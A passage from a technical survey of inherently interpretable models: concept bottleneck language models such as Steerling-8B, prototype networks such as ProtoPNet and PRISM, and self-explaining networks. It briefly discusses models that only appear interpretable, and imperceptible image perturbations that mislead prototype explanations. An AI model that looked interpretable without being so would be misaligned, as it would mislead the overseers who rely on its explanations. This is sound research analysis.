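| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Adversarial training greatly improved control. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, but on the two datasets with more than two concepts, those results were two to three times the chance rate. The improvement doesn't prove that the unnamed units contain no concept information, because they were trained only to prevent a linear classifier from detecting it.

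The model's text was somewhat less fluent than an ordinary fine-tuned model's on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity (how hard the text is for another language model to predict). On Yelp, its perplexity was 13.0, against 6.6 for the ordinary model. A more basic limitation is that four concepts are too few to specify much of the text. A user can ask for sports news, but almost everything that determines the next word of a match report must come through the unnamed units.

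### A library of 33,732 concepts

The company Guide Labs tried a far longer list in Steerling-8B, a language model it released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described the model in detail in August. That month, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

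Madsen and colleagues looked for an existing list of concepts. One had 40,000 entries, but these were single words, which could not express broader ideas. The features of sparse autoencoders may not mean anything to people, and lists like the one in CB-LLM covered only narrow tasks. So they built their own library, Atlas, in three stages.

In the first stage, software cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, and a 24-billion-parameter language model tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and other properties. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The second stage grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent. The model then named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The third stage trained a smaller network to assign the resulting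 concepts to new text, which then labelled about 11 billion chunks. Its 33,732 concepts include roughly 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. Nearly all the rest are subjects, such as academic publishing.

The labels are only adequate. A language model rated the relevance of the concepts assigned to new chunks at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Madsen and colleagues chose this lenient standard because they preferred extra labels to missing ones.

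Nine annotators also judged whether a sample of 100 concepts was recognisable, seeing only the words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. They gave Atlas's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The names therefore suit the words well, at least in this small sample, but a good name doesn't help when people don't recognise the words as a single concept.

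Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that researchers should choose a language model's concepts deliberately, as they choose its tokens or attention mechanism, instead of looking for concepts after training. The paper contains no experiments. It classifies existing methods by the stage at which concepts enter and by whether they come from the model's own activations or from a resource that people defined. Atlas fits neither category neatly because its concepts come from another language model's tags.

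Shani also asks who should decide where one concept ends and another begins. In Atlas, the boundaries depend largely on the training text. When Madsen and colleagues sorted Atlas's concepts using the Library of Congress book classification, 38% fell under science and 8% under medicine.

### Taking a logit apart

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with those where it is most confident, rather than always predicting the next token. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts usually span several tokens. Training with masks also teaches the model to recognize missing information, so they can estimate a prompt word's influence by comparing it with a mask. The concept module doesn't require a diffusion model, and they also tested it in ordinary left-to-right models.

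The module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the weights that compute the logits. The transformer produces a final vector $h$ at each position, and the module splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

For the first part, a small network gives each known concept an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept has its own direction, learned in training, and $\hat{k}$ is the sum of these directions weighted by the activations. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left of $h$. Because the logits are linear in $h$, the logit of a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ splits in the same way:

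$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and $h$ is (2, 1). The known concept "legal language" has the direction (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). One unknown concept has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 0.8, and contributes (0, 0.8). That leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.2). If the output weights are (1.5, 0.5) for "court" and (−0.5, 1) for "garden", the logits are:

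| Part | "court" | "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal language" | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Unknown concept | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Logit | 3.5 | 0.0 |

With these logits, "court" is about 33 times as probable as "garden". Removing "legal language" while holding the other parts fixed changes the logits to 0.8 and 0.9, which makes "garden" slightly more probable. A reader can therefore use the table to calculate the edit's exact effect on the output.

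But the sum would be exact with any concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the other parts leave over. If the researchers had shuffled the names or used random directions, the three parts would still add up to the logit. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the sum could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual carried most of the prediction. Whether the parts mean anything depends on how the model learned them.

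### Four losses and the defences against leakage

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights in the main run. The first is the usual error in predicting tokens.

The second compares the known concepts with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't specify which tokens express the concept, so the model calculates the probability that concept $c$ appears at least once:

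$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}),$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at token $t$ and the product runs over the chunk's masked tokens. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the result is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64. One confident token is enough to satisfy the label.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts would not account for, which keeps the residual small. An independence loss penalises correlations between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

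These losses don't stop a known concept from carrying information beyond what its name describes, so Madsen and colleagues borrowed from the independent training of 2020. Early in training, the model computes its logits from Atlas's labels instead of its own concept activations, so the token loss can't push extra information into the activations. The share of steps that use the labels falls to half during the main run. In a smaller test, reducing this share to zero in the main run did not affect the model's language ability, but a rating of how well the concepts' directions matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7.

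The company followed the main run with a shorter stage of training, which it calls mid-training. In this stage the share does fall to zero, because no labels will be available when people use the model. Mid-training also drops the residual at random in 30% of cases, penalises correlations between the residual and the known concepts, and limits each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts.

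*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original design, which had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. When Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters this way, it scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual and 0.25 for guessing. Madsen and colleagues judged the loss too great and kept the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several tests. The residual may therefore matter more during training than afterwards.

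### The scaling study

Many researchers expect a readable model to perform worse, and the loss in performance could grow with model size. Ismail and colleagues had called the concept module a "fixed tax", meaning that it causes a small, constant loss. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without the module.

They say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the fitted models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets, so the claim about large models rests mainly on one run.

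In both pairs of families, the fitted error fell slightly faster with compute in the models with the module. This is probably an artefact. Every model used the same library, so the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This made the smallest models unusually bad for their size, so the improvement with scale looks steeper than it is. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The fits don't suggest that the extra error from the module grows with scale, but they are poor evidence that it stays constant. The study also has no 8-billion-parameter model without the module to compare directly with Steerling-8B.

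The best fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. On seven standard tests, the model compares with other open models of similar size as follows:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, and Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10%. These models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so some of the gap may be unrelated to interpretability. Steerling-8B was also trained on little mathematics and code, and a badly chosen masking schedule reduced its general knowledge late in the main training run. The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. It then scored 33.6 on six tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4.

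Madsen and colleagues also report that their measures of interpretability improve with compute. This is well supported for some measures, but not for the separation of known from unknown concepts. A fit based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the actual loss was lower, and so better, at 1.55. A second fit, which treated model size and amount of data separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, much better than the actual loss. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86.

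### How much of the output do the named concepts explain?

The main measure is concept contribution. For each prediction, it is the sum of the absolute values of the known and unknown parts of the logit, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts. For "court" in the example, this is (2.7 + 0.4)/3.5, or 0.89. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 after mid-training.

The 0.876 figure pools concepts that have names with concepts that don't. If the unknown concept had contributed 2.7 to "court" and "legal language" only 0.4, the score would have been the same, although the named part would explain very little. A model could therefore score 0.876 even if unlabelled concepts contributed most to its predictions. The formula could easily give a share for the known concepts alone, but Madsen and colleagues report only the combined number in their main text. An earlier Guide Labs figure of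 over 84% also combines the two.

Researchers can try to name the unknown concepts after training, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. The same post criticises post-hoc methods such as sparse autoencoders because a model's activations can be divided up in infinitely many ways, with no way to tell which is right. The unknown concepts have much the same problem, since training specifies what they should add up to but not how to divide that total among 101,196 directions. This part of Steerling-8B resembles a sparse autoencoder trained together with the rest of the model, and the names given to its concepts have the same weaknesses as other names for features.

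There is more evidence about the known concepts. Given a text with a concept and one without it, the model scores the first higher 96.2% of the time, according to Guide Labs, though the labels it has to match come from Atlas, not people. In another test, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most fit the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means a good match with minor noise and 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens. This result is more impressive because nothing in training directly required these tokens to fit. However, the test measures how a concept affects the output, not when the concept is active.

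None of the company's four measures tests for leakage into the known concepts. These concepts have graded activations between 0 and 1, and activations of this kind leaked in image bottlenecks. The independence loss checks only for linear correlations, a limitation it shares with concept whitening. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is the right one because the model computes its logits linearly. This is a fair argument about how the logits are computed, but it doesn't show that removing a concept from the known part removes it from the model.

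The larger gap is that the concepts describe only the vector that comes out of the last of Steerling-8B's 32 ordinary transformer layers, not the computation that produces it. An early layer could determine that the next word is "court", and the model could then activate "legal language" because that concept goes with the word, just as an image bottleneck can infer a bird's attributes from its species. The sum would still be exact, and "legal language" would still appear to be the main reason for "court".

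The release also drew an objection familiar in AI safety, that training a model to score well on a measure of readability may produce one that only looks readable, with named concepts that have no effect on its decisions. Steerling-8B's known concepts do affect its decisions, because they are terms in the sum that produces the logits. But the losses reward activations that match Atlas's labels, whatever reasoning led to the output, so good scores on those labels are weak evidence that the concepts describe the reasoning.

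Madsen and colleagues use "inherently interpretable" more narrowly than the name suggests. They define it as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a given concept added to a logit, and write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They also distinguish whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept from whether the concept's name accurately describes it. The design ensures correct predictions for the final sum, but the accuracy of the names has to be tested, and the evidence on it is mixed.

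### Steering Steerling

If a model relies on a concept's direction, adding that direction should make the concept appear in the model's text. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts by adding each concept's direction to the activations in the transformer's later layers. They compared this with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

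| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after the main run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering produced more of the concept than prompting but greatly reduced the quality of the text. About a third of the concepts could not be activated at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues say this is because the model was never trained with such changes. During mid-training they added four short phases in which they injected a concept's direction and trained the model to respond with suitable words. Steering's scores improved, but its combined score was still slightly below the combined score for prompting before those phases.

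This result is disappointing for a model with 33,732 built-in directions, but it doesn't contradict the exact sum. The injection passes through ordinary layers before it reaches the concept module, and those layers can respond in ways the sum doesn't cover.

Removing a concept can also make unrelated words more likely. Each concept's direction lowers the logits of some tokens, so subtracting the direction raises those logits. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", for example, words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They now apply the subtraction only to tokens that the concept favours.

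An outside test was also discouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values, and tried other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its title, "mechanistic methods cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". The study wrongly describes all of Steerling-8B's known concepts as medical, so it may not have used the concept library as the model's makers intended.

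### Putting the bottleneck in a second model

Building a language model around concepts requires training it from scratch or retraining it heavily, but most people want explanations of models that already exist. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), from the research organisation Transluce, puts the bottleneck in a separate system that explains the original model, which stays unchanged. An encoder reads the original model's activations and compresses them into a few active concepts. A decoder then has to use those concepts to predict how the text continues.

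Training needs only ordinary web text, with no labelling and no equivalent of Atlas. But nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so people have to work out what they mean afterwards. Some concepts also stop being active during training, so the researchers added a loss to prevent this. Without it, both the accuracy of the concepts' descriptions and the range of ideas they covered levelled off or declined.

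The decoder is fully a bottleneck model because it gets information about the activations only through the concepts. The original model has no such constraint, so, as with a probe, it may never use a concept that helps the decoder.

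## Can a model explain itself by pointing to examples?

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, written by people or, as with Steerling-8B, compiled by software, while a prototype model needs only ordinary class labels. It explains a decision by matching part of a photograph to a similar-looking part of a training photograph. Nobody has to name what the two parts have in common, which saves a great deal of labelling but leaves readers to work out the resemblance themselves.

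### From whole digits to parts of birds

The first network of this kind from Rudin's group recognised handwritten digits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, a paper published the following year, trained an encoder to compress each image into 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers, and classifies an image by its distances from them. A decoder turns the prototypes back into pictures that people can look at. Two terms in the training objective tie the prototypes $p_j$ to the encoded training images $f(x_i)$:

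$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2.$$

Training keeps every prototype close to at least one training image and every training image close to at least one prototype. The prototype network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for a similar network without prototypes.

The decoder could not produce realistic pictures of natural scenes, however, and whole images make crude comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, published in 2019, solved both problems with ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". It turns a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors and compares each vector with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. The score for prototype $p_j$ comes from the closest vector $\tilde z$ anywhere in the grid:

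$$g_j = \max_{\tilde z}\, \log \frac{\|\tilde z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|\tilde z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, an invented photograph might give these scores:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Woodpecker's wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Sparrow's head | 1 | 0.7 |
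| Sparrow's wing | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A final linear layer adds up the weighted scores for each species. If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, "woodpecker" gets 7.0 and "sparrow" gets 1.8, which makes "woodpecker" about 180 times as probable. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing.

Training has three stages. The first moves patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. The second, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of its species, so researchers can display a piece of a real photograph instead of a decoded image. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change correct predictions that the network made with enough confidence. The third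 adjusts the linear layer and pushes the weights connecting each prototype to other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on resemblance to one species as evidence against another.

Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and measured accuracy on cropped bird photographs:

| Base network | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
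| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 3.5 points, and the two VGG networks improved. Adding the logits of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has three times as many prototypes to consider.

### Similar to whom?

ProtoPNet's similarity scores determine its answer. But the network measures distances between lists of activations, while a person compares parts of two photographs. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the two kinds of similarity agree.

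One experiment started with photographs in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype sensibly, such as a bird's head to another head of the same species. It then changed pixel values to move the match elsewhere, by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one case, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score than before. It still named the right species, so the wrong match could not be detected from its answer.

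In the second experiment, they heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEGs, as might happen when data come from different sources, and trained new networks. The networks matched similar-looking parts with high scores on compressed test photographs, but the scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell on uncompressed versions of the same photographs. The networks had partly learned to recognise compression, yet the explanation would show two similar heads, suggesting that the network had identified the species by its head.

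Specially designed noise can fool almost any neural network, so the first experiment is weak evidence against prototypes in particular. The second is more damaging because nobody tampered with the test photographs. A similarity score can carry information that the displayed patch doesn't reveal, much as a bottleneck's "fur" value can carry information about more than fur. Hoffmann and colleagues made the networks more robust by training them on altered images, but this reduced accuracy somewhat.

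### Is the highlighted patch the right one?

ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This treats each score as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network each score depends on a much larger area. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that a score may depend on the entire image.

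Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured the problem in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). They altered only pixels outside the box, choosing changes that would lower the score. If the box had contained everything that mattered, the score would have stayed the same. ProtoPNet's highest score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. These were worst-case changes, so the rest of the photograph may usually matter less than these results suggest.

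This failure can largely be fixed. Sacha and colleagues altered random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if its similarity map changed when it saw only the highlighted area. The average drop in the score shrank to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs was almost unchanged at 76.5%. The penalty made training take about 40% longer. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) instead limits the area each position can draw on and calculates exactly which pixels it covers.

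Showing what two patches have in common has been harder. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after training. This is post-hoc interpretation, which the model was designed to make unnecessary. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype. If all of them are the same shade of blue, a reader can guess that colour matters.

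Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on models of this kind in *This looks like what?* (2025) and regard the gap between human and machine similarity as unresolved. Even when shown several patches, readers still have to infer the concept. The survey also reports that training the same model twice can produce different prototypes, and that researchers have no agreed way to judge the explanations. In the HIVE study, people rated the matches, and their ratings often differed from the models' scores.

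*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that several prototypes still tend to settle on the same region of an image, because training for accuracy outweighs the penalties meant to keep them apart. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that, judged by accuracy, a recent prototype model was as vulnerable as ordinary models to attacks on images of ballots. The hope was that prototype models would be harder to fool, since an attacker might have to fake the explanation too.

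*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an image model that keeps the parts of an object separate. When the researchers replaced one part with the same part from another class, that part's evidence pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the old one in at most 0.5%. The contributions of the other parts hardly changed. The paper notes that an exact sum of contributions proves little by itself, as with Steerling-8B.

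### Prototypes for text

Only two of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed deal with text, though their survey covers only leading venues and papers that cite ProtoPNet. Prototype models for text, such as ProtoTEx (2022), ProtoryNet (2023) and Proto-LM (2023), are mostly classifiers that compare a text with learned prototypes and choose its class based on the similarities. Despite its name, Proto-LM classifies text rather than generating it.

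With text, it isn't even clear what a prototype should be. Two film reviews may share a topic, a tone, a phrase or only a length, and a reader can't see the resemblance at a glance. The survey says the developer of ProtoryNet wanted formal requirements for linguistic prototypes, and cites a proposal from linguistics that a prototype must be an affirmative statement in the active voice. This requirement would exclude much of what a language model has to write.

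Nearest-neighbour language models, introduced by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues in 2020, use actual examples. The model saves its internal vector at every position in a collection of text, together with the token that came next. When it makes a prediction, it finds the saved vectors closest to the current one and mixes in the tokens that followed them:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{near}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y).$$

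If the neighbours give "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.4 and the neighbours' weight $\lambda$ is 0.25, the result is 0.5. The method was designed to improve prediction, and explanation was a by-product. But the retrieved examples contribute a definite share of the output, which most later systems for tracing training data can't offer.

### PRISM

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and Guide Labs, revived the Duke design for models that generate text. A direct copy of ProtoPNet would need a weight between every prototype and every token in the vocabulary. With 16,384 prototypes and about 50,000 tokens, that is over 800 million weights, more than half the size of the paper's largest model.

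Their design, PRISM, avoids this by making the prototypes vectors of the same kind as the transformer's final vector $z$. It measures the cosine similarity between $z$ and each prototype (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), sets negative values to zero and keeps only the highest few, such as 32. These are the activations $a_i$. Whatever the active prototypes do not account for goes into a residual $r$:

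$$z = \sum_i a_i p_i + r, \qquad \ell = \sum_i a_i W p_i + W r.$$

All the prototypes share the model's ordinary output weights $W$, so each one adds only a single vector. In one model trained on simple children's stories, for the text "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype raised the logit of "bit", while another favoured "love", "care" and "creativity".

The sum is exact for the same reason as Steerling-8B's. Training makes these vectors prototypes by reusing the terms $R_1$ and $R_2$ from the digit network, with cosine similarity in place of distance. In the children's-story model, adding these terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token vector from 0.179 to 0.987, while the prediction error rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Before the word "cake" in a birthday story, the leading prototype promoted "cake", "pastry" and "batter". Without the two terms,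 the leading prototype promoted "tiger", "gorilla" and "child".

PRISM drops projection. Ley and colleagues argue that a training passage has only one next token, whereas a prototype should represent the range of tokens that could follow similar passages. Each PRISM prototype is therefore the centre of a cluster of examples and does not correspond exactly to any single training passage.

They tested models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters against ordinary models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the test score is an average over seven multiple-choice tests:

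| Model size and training text | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: PRISM | Test score: ordinary | Test score: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

The model in the fourth row came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer of them active at once, so its size may not explain why the performance gap seems to disappear. On the Nemotron text, a model of the same size did clearly worse than its ordinary counterpart, and caught up only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. At the largest size, the prototypes add only 1.7% to the parameters and slow training by less than 3%.

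PRISM has prototypes only at the output, so it can show which ones raised a token's logit but not how the earlier layers activated them. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) replaces self-attention with prototypes, and its performance is close to that of the original. However, its prototypes may be of a different kind, since Ley and colleagues note that some recent designs use "prototype" for internal channels that have no tie to training examples.

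### Resemblance, use and removal

Suppose a language model answers a medical question and a paragraph from its training data appears beside the answer. The paragraph might only resemble the answer, the model might have used something it stored from the paragraph to compute the answer, or the answer might have been different if the paragraph had been missing from the training data. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, if the training data contained fifty copies of the paragraph, the model could have learned the answer from them and still give the same answer with one copy removed.

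| Method | Resemblance | Use | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | By the network's own measure | Yes, of a vector from a training patch | Not shown |
| Nearest-neighbour language model | By the model's own measure | Yes, of stored examples | Exact for the store, unknown for the model's weights |
| PRISM | By the model's own measure | Of the prototype, not the passages shown with it | Estimated, without retraining |
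| Steerling-8B's retrieval | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Influence functions | Not required | Not shown | Estimated |

In ProtoPNet, the prototype is numerically identical to a patch from one training photograph, so the network does use part of that photograph. But many photographs shaped the prototype before it was projected onto that patch. If researchers deleted that photograph and retrained the network, the next-closest patch might well be almost as good.

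The passages that PRISM displays help people interpret a prototype, but the model doesn't use them when it generates text. There is good evidence that the prototypes themselves affect the output. Ley and colleagues picked out 86 prototypes whose favoured tokens matched a list of sexual keywords, then subtracted five times their usual contribution to the logits. The average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of quality. They describe this as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data, which overstates the result. Subtracting five times the contribution does more than cancel the prototypes' effect, because it pushes the model away from those words. The rest of the network has also learned from the same data.

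Influence functions address removal more directly. Pang Wei Koh, who later led the work on concept bottlenecks, and Percy Liang applied this statistical method to neural networks in 2017. For a training example $s$ and an output $q$, the score is

$$I(s, q) = \nabla L_q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_s.$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ describe how the errors on $q$ and $s$ change with the model's weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around the final weights. The result estimates how the error on $q$ would change if $s$ counted slightly more or less in training. The estimate assumes that training has settled at a single best solution, but language models are not trained that way. Ley and colleagues cite several studies in which the estimates failed to match the effect of retraining without the example.

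PRISM speeds up such estimates by calculating them only for the prototypes and by doing most of the work in advance and storing the results. On a model with 124 million parameters, it was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established approximation. Using only the prototypes made the calculation twice as fast, and storage accounted for the rest of the gain. The two methods ranked many of the same training texts highly, but Ley and colleagues did not check either ranking by retraining the model. They acknowledge that their estimates leave out how retraining would change the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes are active.

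Madsen and colleagues say Steerling-8B can trace an output to input tokens, concepts and training data. They describe tracing to training data as retrieving "similar training data", which supports only a claim of resemblance. Unlike the named concepts, the retrieved passages are not part of the sum that produces the logits. Someone looking for the source of a mistake could use the passages as leads, but would need other evidence to show that one of them caused it.

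### Why prototypes had fewer successors

Elhadri and colleagues report that the number of papers on part-prototype models rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that the field may have stalled because its open problems are hard, though they also note that four surveys inflated the 2023 count. No study has tested why language researchers adopted concepts so much more readily than prototypes, but the PRISM experiments suggest some likely reasons.

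Researchers can use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a model someone else trained. Prototypes are much harder to add after training. When Ley and colleagues added them to an already trained children's-story model, the average similarity between prototypes and their nearest token vectors reached 0.473 at best, against 0.987 when they trained everything together. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so the difficulty of adding prototypes later was probably a serious obstacle.

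People who mainly wanted to see sources also had an easier option, which was to have the model search a collection of documents while answering and show what it found. This didn't require changing how the model makes predictions.

Concepts also have names, which make them easy to search for, discuss and steer with. Prototypes were meant to make names unnecessary, and they nearly did for images such as a bird's head. For text, Ley and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each prototype based on the tokens it promotes and the passages closest to it. The labels included "imaging terms" and "water bodies". A PRISM prototype therefore has a direction, an activation and a machine-written name, like a sparse autoencoder feature. The main difference is that training has kept the prototype close to real examples.

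## Can a model give its own reasons?

The self-explaining neural network of 2018 learns its own concepts, unlike a concept bottleneck, and computes how much weight to give each one for each input. Language researchers had already built models that pick out a few words of a text as the reason for a prediction. Today's language models usually give reasons as text that they write before answering.

### A sum whose weights change

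Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They replaced the inputs with a few learned concepts, $h(x)$, and let a second network compute new weights, $\theta(x)$, for every input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^{\top} h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

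A classifier computes one set of weights per class. Suppose a network with three concepts receives a handwritten 7:

| Concept | Value | Weight for "7" | Contribution | Weight for "2" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat top | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.1 | | 0.1 |

If the totals are logits, "7" is about 55 times as probable as "2", and the rows of the table are the explanation. In a real network of this kind, the concepts come without names. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the training images that activate each concept most and leave readers to work out what the images have in common.

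The formula alone guarantees very little. A network could set a single concept to 1 for every image and let the weights do all the work, which would make it an ordinary black box written as a sum. Training therefore minimises three terms:

$$L_y(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)\big\| + \xi\, L_h(x, \hat{x}).$$

The first term is the error in the answer. The middle term keeps the weights stable by comparing how the output changes when the input changes slightly, $\nabla_x f$, with how it would change if the weights stayed fixed and only the concepts changed. The matrix $J_h$ records how each concept responds to each part of the input. The last term is the error in rebuilding the input from the concepts, and reducing it makes the concepts retain information about the input.

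Suppose a model has one input, which is also its only concept, and the weight equals the input, so that $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the explanation gives a weight of 3, but a small increase in the input raises the output by about six times as much. The penalty is the difference between the slope of 6 and the weight of 3, which is 3. If the weight were 3 for every input, the output would be $3x$, its slope would match the stated weight, and the penalty would be zero.

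Accuracy hardly fell. On handwritten digits, it was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On the COMPAS data, the network's accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it reached 78.56%, about normal for a network of its size.

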